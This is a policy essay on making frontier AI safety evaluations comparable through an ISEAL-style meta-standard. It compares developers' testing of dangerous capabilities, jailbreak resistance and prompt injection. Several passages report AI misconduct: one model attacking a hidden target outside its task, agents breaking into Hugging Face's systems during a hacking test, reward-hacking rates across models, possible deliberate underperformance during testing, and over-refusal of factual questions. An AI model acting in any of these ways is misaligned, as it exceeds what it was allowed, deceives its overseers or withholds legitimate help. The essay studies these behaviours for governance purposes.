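# Meta-standards for harmonising AI safety evaluation across developers

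## What AI developers test and why their results are hard to compare

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models before release and publish some of the results. The tests check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, whether it behaves as intended, and whether its safeguards work. Each developer chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and sets its own threshold for what counts as dangerous, so readers comparing two developers' results often cannot tell which model poses the greater risk.

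One possible remedy is a meta-standard, a standard that sets out how those who write or run other standards must work. Sustainability labels already operate under one. Whether the idea could work for AI depends first on what developers test now and where their results cannot be compared.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, or of the safeguards around it. Developers describe a new model and its test results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a typical evaluation. The test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with a picture, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. GPT-6 Astra scored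 55.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for the 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited.

This is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. It does not show whether Astra would help a person with bad intentions. Finding that out requires safety evaluations, which test either how a model behaves or whether its safeguards hold.

To test behaviour, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden code. It then planted a second code in the system that runs the exercise, where the model was not supposed to look. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack aimed at the second code in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

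Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different kind of test, which examined safeguards. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software with known flaws. The firm never obtained a complete working attack from that model alone.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with stricter and looser filters, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which configuration was tested. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, because testers can't find out whether the model can answer a question if a filter blocks it. Outside testers cannot always turn the safeguards off. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of the earlier Claude Fable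 5 in which the filters blocked some prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Scores that included the redirected prompts partly measured Opus 4.8's performance.

### Who runs the tests, and how a score becomes a decision

Developers run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic states, but they also bring in specialists. SecureBio and the security firm Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten working days to examine how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied how easily an overseer could follow Astra's reasoning, but had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model acts on its own. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no standards govern how evaluators work with developers or what their reports include.

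A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, called High and Critical. OpenAI judged Astra in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

Interpreting the virology score took considerable judgement. Astra easily exceeded OpenAI's "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It also passed two of three further tests of laboratory skill, with its refusals counted as correct answers, and fell short on the third. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative. Given these mixed results, it decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution.

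The decisive evidence in cybersecurity came from a test in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a web browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, with no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks, and OpenAI judged that it met the Critical threshold. At that level, the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group then advised on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient for a public launch.

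### Where the developers' documents differ

Developers assess overlapping but different sets of risks. Besides chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, Anthropic assesses the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a separate threat, and it has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also covers manipulation, includes radiological and nuclear information alongside chemical and biological information, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. None of OpenAI's three verdicts on Astra covers manipulation.

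Developers also use different capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary of the company's updated policy, describes new "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level". Google and OpenAI both use the word "Critical" but define it separately.

Results might be easier to compare where two developers use the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cards two days apart in September 2026, and the cards share several tests, including SecureBio's virology questions, ExploitGym, and ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks, and the test divides progress towards each attack into 16 steps.

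| Test | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct; threshold 31% (80th-percentile expert) | 58%; threshold 22.1% (average expert) |
| ExploitBench | 100%, pooling five attempts at each flaw | Average of 11.8 steps out of 16 per uninterrupted attempt; complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs |
| ExploitGym | Success rate by amount of text the model produces, with no time limit | Number of successes within two hours and within six hours |

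The gap in the ExploitBench row may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete attack. A model that succeeded once and made no progress in the other four attempts would score 100% on that flaw, whereas averaging over attempts would give it 20%. OpenAI also warns that Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead.

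ExploitGym has a similar problem: a limit on text favours a terse model and a limit on hours favours a fast one.

Scores on the virology questions are hard to compare because testers handle refusals differently. OpenAI's higher figure counts each refusal as a correct answer, to get a cautious upper bound. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on its own questions, excluded the ones it refused, and got 57.8%. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of its model with the training against harmful answers removed.

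Even the software that administers the questions can affect scores. When Anthropic updated its software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic considers these shifts too small to matter for risk, which seems right, but they are larger than the gap of about two points between Astra's unadjusted score and Mythos 5.1's.

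The developers' risk ratings differ more than their models' test scores. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, while Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at hacking to date, in the lower of two tiers. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to conduct operations completely on its own, with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is unclear from the two documents whether Astra is more dangerous or Anthropic's upper tier is simply harder to reach.

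Testers also sometimes disagree about the same model. Irregular saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw it defeat a hardened kernel within 12 hours.

The way developers report results also makes them harder to compare. OpenAI cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in its new ones, and it revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic relies partly on internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, and it has redacted many of them from the public record. It also takes most of its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so a chart in one company's card can mix several companies' methods.

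### Four things that could be harmonised

"Comparable evaluations" might mean four things. Developers could use the same questions and tasks. They could follow a common procedure for such things as the model version, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the treatment of refusals. They could report results in a common format. Or they could agree on how to draw conclusions, so that the same evidence would put any company's model at the same level of danger.

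Developers have already begun to share tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The benchmark is meant to focus on what a successful jailbreak leads to, not only whether one occurred. The September system cards shared the virology questions, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but without a shared procedure, none of the three yielded a clean comparison between Astra and Mythos 5.1.

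Two companies with identical results could still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how much risk to accept, and no rule about testing will resolve that disagreement.

Meta-standards address whoever runs a scheme and leave the technical content to that scheme, so one for AI evaluation would presumably act mainly on procedure and reporting. It would not contain virology questions or set a threshold for danger. It could, for example, require the organisation behind an evaluation scheme to set a rule on refusals and to make testers publish results for each attempt alongside any pooled score. If both companies had published results for each attempt on ExploitBench, their different headline figures would have mattered much less, because readers could have calculated either figure for either model.

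### One method, several developers' models

A more direct way to compare models is for one tester to apply the same method to all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in early summer 2025. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

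Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Whether declining or answering counts as safer depends on how the test scores refusals and errors. The two companies did not present the exercise as an exact comparison, since each knew its own models far better than the other's.

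The second case comes from Gray Swan (2026), an outside security company that also tests models privately for AI developers. It launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 and funds the tracker's public evaluations itself. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, where an AI agent exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task it was given.

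iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. (Gray Swan's own announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%.) The same organisation ran the same scenarios on every model, so differences between developers' methods can't easily explain the gap.

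The tracker does not necessarily rank developers by overall safety. Google DeepMind had the worst cheating score in that list, but it also had the two models that best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

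A model's measured cheating rate also depends on who tests it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%. That is nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Opus 5.5 still has the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. The shortcuts CheatBench counts include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work.

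In a study of its own evaluations, AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used another AI model to search the records for such cases. Because that model may miss some, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If an agent copied a competitor's work where no rule forbade it, the Center for AI Safety could count that as cheating while AISI might not.

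## What a meta-standard is and how the ISEAL Code works

Under a meta-standard, AISI and the Center for AI Safety could each keep their own definition of cheating, even if they disagreed about whether copying a competitor's work counts. But both would have to write the definition down, explain which harm the test helps to prevent, take comments from outsiders before changing it, and publish what they learned about the test's failures.

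### Standards for people who write standards

Fransen (2015), in *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance*, describes meta-standards as "standards about standard setting". For example, a coffee grower who wants the Rainforest Alliance's label has to follow its rules for farms. The Rainforest Alliance is itself a member of ISEAL, an association of organisations that run sustainability schemes, and ISEAL has rules for it. These cover how the Rainforest Alliance writes its farm rules, how it checks growers and what it lets companies claim on a packet, but not how to grow coffee.

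ISEAL calls an organisation like the Rainforest Alliance a scheme owner. A scheme owner is responsible for the standard, for how auditors check compliance and for the claims that users may make. Mundle, Beisheim and Berger (2017) assume that meta-standards can preserve what earlier partnerships learned, which would spare newcomers some of the same mistakes.

Accreditation is narrower. It formally recognises that a checking body is competent and impartial, so an accreditor examines auditors and need not help write the rules they apply. In sustainable tourism, different groups took on accreditation and rule-writing. Derkx recounts in *Meta-governance in the Realm of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* that the Rainforest Alliance began work in 2000 on a global body to accredit tourism certifiers. Eight years later there was still no international baseline standard to build the accreditation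 around. A separate partnership, which the United Nations Foundation had brought together, wrote one and launched it in October 2008. The two groups merged in 2010.

A government can also pass a law that makes firms regulate themselves. It could require every AI developer to write and follow a safety framework, and fine those that don't. Fransen notes that scholars of public policy often have the state in mind when they write about the regulation of self-regulation. ISEAL has no such legal power. Schemes join voluntarily and can leave at any time, and ISEAL's rules don't bind the farms and fishing boats that the schemes certify.

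ISEAL mainly harmonises how its members work, not the substance of their standards. Derkx thinks this helps explain why members let a central secretariat lead, because organisations fight less over their procedures than over what their standards require. It also limits what ISEAL can tell buyers. Fransen reports that ISEAL can't declare one member better or fairer than another, since its members want to defend what makes them distinctive. By extension, a similar AI code could show that two organisations ran their evaluations properly, but not which had the better test.

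In 2003, six organisations concerned with working conditions in clothing factories merged their codes of conduct into a single draft. Wherever the codes differed, they took the provision that protected workers most. According to Derkx, they could not agree on how to implement the draft and check compliance, and they never finalised it, although they used it when revising their own codes. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions but score them differently.

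ISEAL has detailed rules about how organisations make decisions, but it largely lets each scheme choose how to measure, provided that the scheme documents its method and applies it consistently. Two developers could therefore comply with an equivalent AI code and still report virology scores that can't be compared, although readers would at least know why. To get comparable scores, the code would have to be stricter about measurement than ISEAL is.

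There may also be more than one meta-standard. Fransen describes several rivals to ISEAL in coffee and cocoa. In 2011 the Danish Standards Foundation proposed a European standard for sustainable cocoa, saying that people in the industry found the variety of existing standards confusing. ISEAL lobbied against it, arguing that the new standard would be weaker than its members' standards and would confuse consumers further. The European Committee for Standardization went ahead in 2012, and ISEAL joined the consultation. Fransen explains the rivalry politically. Food brands wanted a cheap baseline that many farmers could meet, while ISEAL's members wanted to protect their more demanding labels. AI developers, safety nonprofits and governments could split along similar lines.

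### How three codes became one

ISEAL began writing codes of good practice in the 2000s. Its code on standard-setting was the first to become influential, and codes on impacts and assurance followed. ISEAL (2012) issued the first version of the Assurance Code, and ISEAL (2014) issued a second version of the Impacts Code. According to ISEAL's *Assessing the Impacts of Social and Environmental Standards Systems*, the Impacts Code required each scheme to identify the impact it wanted, define its strategies, choose indicators, collect data and report publicly on the results.

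The present Code replaced all three and incorporated the essential practices from ISEAL's guide to sustainability claims. ISEAL consulted the public twice, in late 2022 and mid-2023, and commissioned a review of NGOs' recommendations and criticisms. Its board approved the text on 29 November 2023. The Code came into force on 1 March 2024, and schemes that already complied with the old codes had 18 months to adjust.

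Version 1.1 of the ISEAL Code took effect on 1 September 2025, with only small changes (ISEAL, 2025). ISEAL made the requirements on remediation (putting right the harm that a scheme uncovers) easier to find, replaced the term "data ownership" with "data rights", and reworded clause 2.2, on governance policies, to match its membership rules. It also added guidance pointing to outside resources on responsible business conduct and dispute resolution. ISEAL states that schemes must reach the same level of performance as under version 1.0. The next full review is due by March 2028.

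### What a scheme owner has to do

ISEAL built the Code around four core activities: setting standards, checking compliance, monitoring results and controlling claims. Other sections cover supporting matters such as strategy, governance and data. For example, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), an early ISEAL member, runs a standard for sustainable fisheries. MSC counts 600 certified fisheries, and the fisheries engaged with its programme account for almost a fifth of the world's marine catch.

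Clause 1.1 requires the scheme owner to document the changes it wants to see in the short, medium and long term, the activities it will use to bring them about, the causal steps between the two, and the major assumptions. ISEAL recommends a theory of change, which is a written account of those steps, but accepts other formats. For a fishing label, the theory might be that shoppers prefer labelled fish, so fisheries fish more carefully to earn the label, and stocks recover. Every step could fail. Shoppers might ignore the label, or the only fisheries that apply might be ones that were already careful, in which case the label would reward them without improving how anyone fishes.

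The owner must also look for harm that the scheme itself might do (clause 1.2). For instance, a strict fishing standard might drive small boats out of the market because their operators can't afford the audits. The scheme owner has to consult people the scheme could affect and record the results. The same clause requires it to identify the most important issues in its field, emerging risks and areas where it has little influence. It must repeat this assessment and recheck its causal reasoning at least every five years (clause 1.3).

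Section 4 of the Code covers the data needed to check whether the reasoning is right. The owner needs controls that keep its data consistent, and it must make sure that partners who handle data for it have adequate controls too. These controls include a protocol for each indicator, which is a quantity measured in a fixed way to show whether an intended result is occurring. Without a shared protocol, one observer might count every seabird that a boat catches while another counts only the dead ones, and their figures couldn't be added together. The owner also has to decide who may see which data, and clause 4.7 requires it to address any barriers to getting the data it needs, for example through contracts. Outside testers of AI models face this kind of barrier because they often can't turn off a model's safeguards.

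Much of the old Impacts Code survives in section 5, on monitoring, evaluation and learning. Clause 5.1 requires an overall plan for this work, and clause 5.2 sets its minimum contents. Over five years the owner must publish something on each of these questions:

- Do the parts of the scheme work as intended?
- Are certified organisations improving?
- Is the scheme doing unintended harm?
- Does it contribute to the impacts it wants?
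- Do its causal steps and assumptions hold?
- Do results differ by gender or between other groups that matter to the scheme?

At least some of the work has to address causation, by assessing how far the scheme itself brought about the changes that people observe.

MSC's share of the world's catch is an indicator of the scheme's reach, and it could grow while fish stocks shrank. MSC's account of Namibia's hake fishery is closer to evidence of improvement. According to MSC, the fishery strengthened its stock assessments, protected sensitive habitats better and reduced its impact on seals and seabirds before it was recertified. But a new law or a demanding customer could have prompted the same changes. Comparing certified fisheries with similar uncertified ones would be a better test.

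The Code also makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. Each published study must include negative as well as positive findings, along with its methods, data sources and possible limitations (clause 5.3). If an owner can't monitor the whole scheme, it needs a clear reason for what it leaves out and a plan to widen the coverage (clause 5.4). Clause 5.7 requires a public list of the indicators the owner regularly reports, so outsiders can notice if one is dropped. At least every two years, the owner must publish a summary of what it has learned and a management response explaining what has changed or will change as a result.

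Suppose MSC's monitoring showed that seabird deaths in certified fisheries weren't falling. Clause 5.6 requires MSC to share its findings at least once a year with its board, its executives and the committee responsible for the standard. The next review of the standard, at most five years after the last, would have to take the finding into account. MSC would then have to either consult on a revision or publicly announce that it was leaving the standard unchanged and give its reasons.

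A new standard needs at least two rounds of public consultation, and a revision needs at least one. ISEAL advises that 60 days has generally been enough for a first round and 30 for a second. The owner must actively seek contributions from groups that rarely take part. Afterwards, it publishes the comments, or accurate summaries of them, and explains how it considered each important issue. It must also assess whether organisations can realistically comply with the proposed standard and whether auditors can audit it.

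Under clause 6.9, a body open to all stakeholders and balanced among them decides the standard's content. This body aims for consensus, with a fallback procedure that the owner defines in advance, and its voting thresholds must prevent any one group from controlling the outcome (clause 6.10). If an AI evaluation scheme adopted the same rule, OpenAI and Anthropic could both have staff on its committee, but developers together could not have enough votes to control it.

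A scheme may allow urgent revisions when a full review would take too long. It may skip consultation if it publicly justifies the urgency, but it must then include the change in its next consultation (clause 6.12). ISEAL gives the example of a standard that restricts certain pesticides, leading farmers to switch to more dangerous ones not yet on the prohibited list.

The guidance reserves this route for unintended harm from the standard itself. A test that has become too easy for AI models might not qualify, although one could argue that a false sense of safety is such a harm. The ordinary route may be too slow, since an owner following the Code's maximum interval could keep a test for five years. OpenAI already suspects that two of its biology tests are too easy.

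The ISEAL Code has a separate section on assurance, which means checking whether an organisation meets a standard. The scheme owner can choose its assurance model, but it must document why that model suits the risks involved and the claims the scheme allows. Schemes that allow stronger claims should therefore require stronger checks.

### How ISEAL checks its members

To become "ISEAL Code Compliant", a scheme that is already an ISEAL member must apply for the status, and ISEAL hires independent evaluators to assess it. An evaluator reviews the scheme's documents and decides whether the scheme complies. If the scheme disputes a finding, ISEAL's Membership Committee handles the dispute. The scheme must correct any shortcomings by a deadline, and information about the improvements becomes public. ISEAL has separate evaluation procedures for members seeking the status and members keeping it.

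An evaluator can learn from documents whether a scheme has a rule about publishing negative findings and whether it has published any. Documents are less useful for finding out what the scheme chose not to investigate. The same would be true in AI, where a system card can show how a developer treats refusals but not whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out its model's full ability.

ISEAL can suspend a scheme that breaks its rules. A suspended scheme may not claim to be Code Compliant, and ISEAL withdraws the status if the scheme doesn't provide sufficient evidence that it has dealt with the problem. On 16 September 2025 ISEAL suspended the Sustainable Eel Group, both as a member and as a Code Compliant scheme. The breaches were all failures to report. The group had broken a rule on promptly disclosing legal proceedings or other significant changes that could damage its own or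 ISEAL's reputation. It had also failed to report changes that could affect an earlier finding of compliance, and to notify ISEAL that it might no longer be following the Code.

The secretariat has not withdrawn any member's status in the past three years, according to the same page. Members may have complied, but they also had few scheduled evaluations for about half of that time, because ISEAL planned a pause from March 2024 until the last quarter of 2025 during the move to the new Code.

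Schemes can also leave voluntarily. GLOBALG.A.P., a farm certification scheme, gave up its membership in January 2024, and GoodWeave, which certifies rugs, gave up its Code Compliant status in February 2025. ISEAL does not give their reasons. The heaviest penalty is losing the right to make a claim, which matters only to schemes whose customers or funders care about that claim. Still, Derkx found that many schemes had improved their standard-setting to comply.

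### Matus and Veale's case for learning from sustainability

ISEAL wrote its Code for sustainability schemes, and none of its clauses mentions AI. But in *Certification systems for machine learning*, Matus and Veale (2022) argued that machine learning certification should build on the structures of sustainability schemes. They observed that prominent efforts to govern machine learning centred instead on networking standards bodies, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

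Matus and Veale's reasoning starts with credence properties, which are product features that buyers find difficult or impossible to observe. For example, a buyer cannot tell from the taste of coffee whether the farm employed children. Their examples from machine learning are how a company collected its data and how much carbon it emitted in training a model. *AI Certification* (2021) similarly treats certification as a way to show outsiders whether an organisation meets its ethical standards and to give insiders a reason to meet them.

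Networking standards work differently because a firm that ignores them hurts itself. A laptop that doesn't follow the IEEE's Wi-Fi standard can't connect to anyone's router. In a preprint of the same paper, Matus and Veale (2021) point out that the main policy problems in machine learning involve no such pressure. A model trained on improperly collected data still runs. They therefore expect networking standards to fail to govern machine learning's hidden properties. They also see similarities between the production of commodities and AI systems, since both depend on long chains of separate contributors and on unequal relations between the centre and the periphery.

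Matus and Veale wrote about machine learning in general, and their claim about hidden properties only partly fits frontier model testing. Outsiders can observe some dangerous behaviour, as Gray Swan's cheating rates show. It is much harder for them to see what a model can do without its filters, or to see the evidence that Anthropic redacts about how much AI is speeding up its research.

A coffee farmer usually knows which pesticides went on the crop, but an AI developer may not know what its own model can do. For instance, OpenAI's experts and the outside firm Irregular reached different findings about Astra's attacks on hardened targets. Certification can pass a seller's knowledge to a buyer, but when the seller is also unsure, somebody has to improve the test first.

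Openness also affects sustainability certification and AI evaluation differently. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, lists transparency among the marks of effective certification and notes that it is central in sustainability. ISEAL requires scheme owners to make their standards freely available, and a farmer who studies a standard and follows it is doing what its writers intended. However, an AI model that has seen the test questions in training may score well without being more capable. An AI code could require evaluators to publish their methods, but it would have to let them keep some questions private.

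Matus and Veale's point about networks holds up better. A model still works if its developer scores ExploitGym differently from other developers. Developers have some reason to use common tests because customers like to compare models, but this pressure is weaker than the risk of being cut off from a network.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that certification can spread without a legal mandate if it helps companies win contracts, especially from large businesses and governments. This seems more likely for risks that affect the customer directly. A bank has an obvious interest in whether an AI agent will follow hidden instructions, but it has less reason to pay for evidence that the same model won't help someone make a virus, because that harm would fall mostly on other people. Sustainability labels face the same difficulty, and they depend on shoppers and retailers who are willing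 to pay for somebody else's benefit.

Most of ISEAL's members work in different sectors and don't compete with one another, which Derkx considers an important reason why they trust it to act for them. An AI code for developers would lack this advantage, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell rival products. Each also writes its own safety framework, runs most of the tests on its own models and announces the verdict, so in ISEAL's terms a developer is the scheme owner, auditor and client at once.

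SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety would fit the role of scheme owner better, because they write tests for other organisations' models. A code could start with evaluators like these. But developers use their own frameworks to decide which models to release, and a code that bound only evaluators would not cover those decisions.

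## Defining the harms an evaluation scheme is meant to reduce

Under the ISEAL Code, a scheme owner begins by writing down the changes it wants to bring about and how it expects to cause them. In AI evaluation it isn't obvious who would write this, because developers, their associations and evaluators each control only part of the path from a test to less harm. A developer decides whether to release a model, an association can make rules for its members, and an evaluator decides what a test measures.

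### Who would own the scheme

The ISEAL Code's glossary allows many kinds of scheme owner, including trade associations, government authorities and the organisations that do the checking. Developers are the easiest place to start because they already have written policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains capability thresholds, planned safeguards and a schedule of public risk reports. If Anthropic were the scheme owner, an ISEAL-style code would apply to the policy behind its release decisions. Anthropic would have to publish the reasoning behind its thresholds, consult outsiders before changing them and give other groups a vote on their content. That would be a large change, since its chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" now decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and its board approves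 policy changes. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, but it will focus on whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

Each developer would also be a separate scheme, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both comply while trying to prevent different harms. An association could state one set of intended impacts for all its members. One reason to want this is Anthropic's argument that the total risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful one paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The code would then bind the association when it writes rules, checks members and approves their claims, while the members would answer to the association. The members would still have to agree on which harms to reduce, and as rivals they may find it easiest to agree on something vague.

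If an evaluator such as SecureBio owned the scheme, the code would cover its questions, its publications and what developers may say about their scores, but not what OpenAI does with a score. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people may misunderstand the significance of a capability, or other priorities may override an accurate result. SecureBio could reasonably aim to help developers and governments know more about a model before its release, but it would be overreaching to promise fewer biological attacks.

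An association seems best suited to reducing harm across the industry, provided outsiders have enough votes to stop it from choosing only the convenient harms. Anthropic would go further, and thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do some of this voluntarily in the meantime.

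### A theory of change for cyberattacks

Suppose the owner wants fewer and less damaging cyberattacks by people using frontier models. Its theory of change might run as follows:

1. A developer tests how well a model can hack.
2. The result shows what the model could do for an attacker.
3. A result above a threshold triggers safeguards.
4. The safeguards stop attackers from using the model's full ability.
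5. Attackers carry out fewer attacks, or their attacks do less damage.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra fit the form of a theory of change, although OpenAI didn't present them as one. Each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

Evaluators can't have a model attack a real bank, so they use substitutes, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls proxy tasks. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real attack. ExploitBench, for instance, tests attacks on one component of a browser, and a model that did badly on it might still trick an employee into handing over a password. Evaluators also need to have thought of every kind of attack that matters. Barnett and Thiergart believe this may be possible for human attackers, if the evaluators know as much as the attackers do, but are more doubtful about an AI acting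 on its own, which might notice openings that people miss.

High scores can also mislead. Astra may have remembered some of the security flaws tested in ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the same component that had become public more recently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

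Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. Poor prompts or missing tools can make a dangerous model look safe. When the worry is misuse, testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using a version without safety training and training it further, while the public gets only monitored access. When the worry is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to justify assuming that testers have brought out everything it can do, because the model might deliberately underperform.

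A threshold has to sit below the point where serious harm begins. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can build attacks on unknown flaws, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls this threshold extremely high. It also criticises the lower High threshold, because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work.

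OpenAI reduced this risk with Astra by acting before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that level, and the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. A developer that follows this practice will sometimes delay a model that turns out to be less capable than feared.

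Safeguards have to work against real attackers. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers will devise tricks that aren't in OpenAI's set, and they can keep trying. OpenAI backs up the refusals with other safeguards, including filters, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. All of these would fail if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

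Even perfect safeguards on Astra might not reduce attacks, because attackers could switch to another company's model or to one they can download. The safeguards could also hinder the people who fix flaws. In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. If they hindered defenders more than attackers, the scheme would make matters worse. OpenAI reported refusal rates but didn't estimate how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets no number either, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

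### What ISO/IEC 42005 covers

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, already offer a joint guide to assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society: ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO (2025) recommends it to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

An organisation that follows the guide decides when to assess a system, what to include and who is responsible. It also sets thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. It records the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data and models, as well as where the system will operate and whom it affects. The organisation then considers the benefits and harms it can reasonably foresee, including those from failures and misuse, and lists its measures to address the harms. Someone approves the assessment, and the organisation keeps it under review.

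*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary of the standard by the law firm CMS, adds that the organisation should estimate the size and likelihood of each impact, and reassess after significant changes, such as new users or new laws. CMS says organisations "must" take many of these steps, but the standard is guidance and doesn't require certification.

If OpenAI assessed Astra this way, it might list software companies that could fix flaws sooner, hospitals that attackers could break into, and security staff whose work would change. It would describe the refusals and the monitoring as measures against misuse. All of this could be accurate even if OpenAI would have added the same safeguards without the cyber tests, in which case the tests would have made no difference. As with Namibia's hake fishery, we can only tell whether the scheme did any good by asking what would have happened without it.

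The two assessments can also cover different harms. While taking the ExploitGym hacking test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so an assessment of Astra's effects could omit the break-in, but an assessment of the testing scheme would have to include it because the test led to the harm.

ISO/IEC 42005 would still help a scheme owner at the start, because a list of the people a model affects would show the owner whom to consult about unintended harm.

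### Which harms count

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 mentions unfair or discriminatory outcomes, damage to the environment and unwanted job losses. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks, meaning harms as severe as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers none of the harms ISO mentions. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Its July 2026 table of thresholds also leaves a gap among severe risks. The table has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's system card two months later sorted models into two cyber tiers. The EU's code of practice has its own list of systemic risks.

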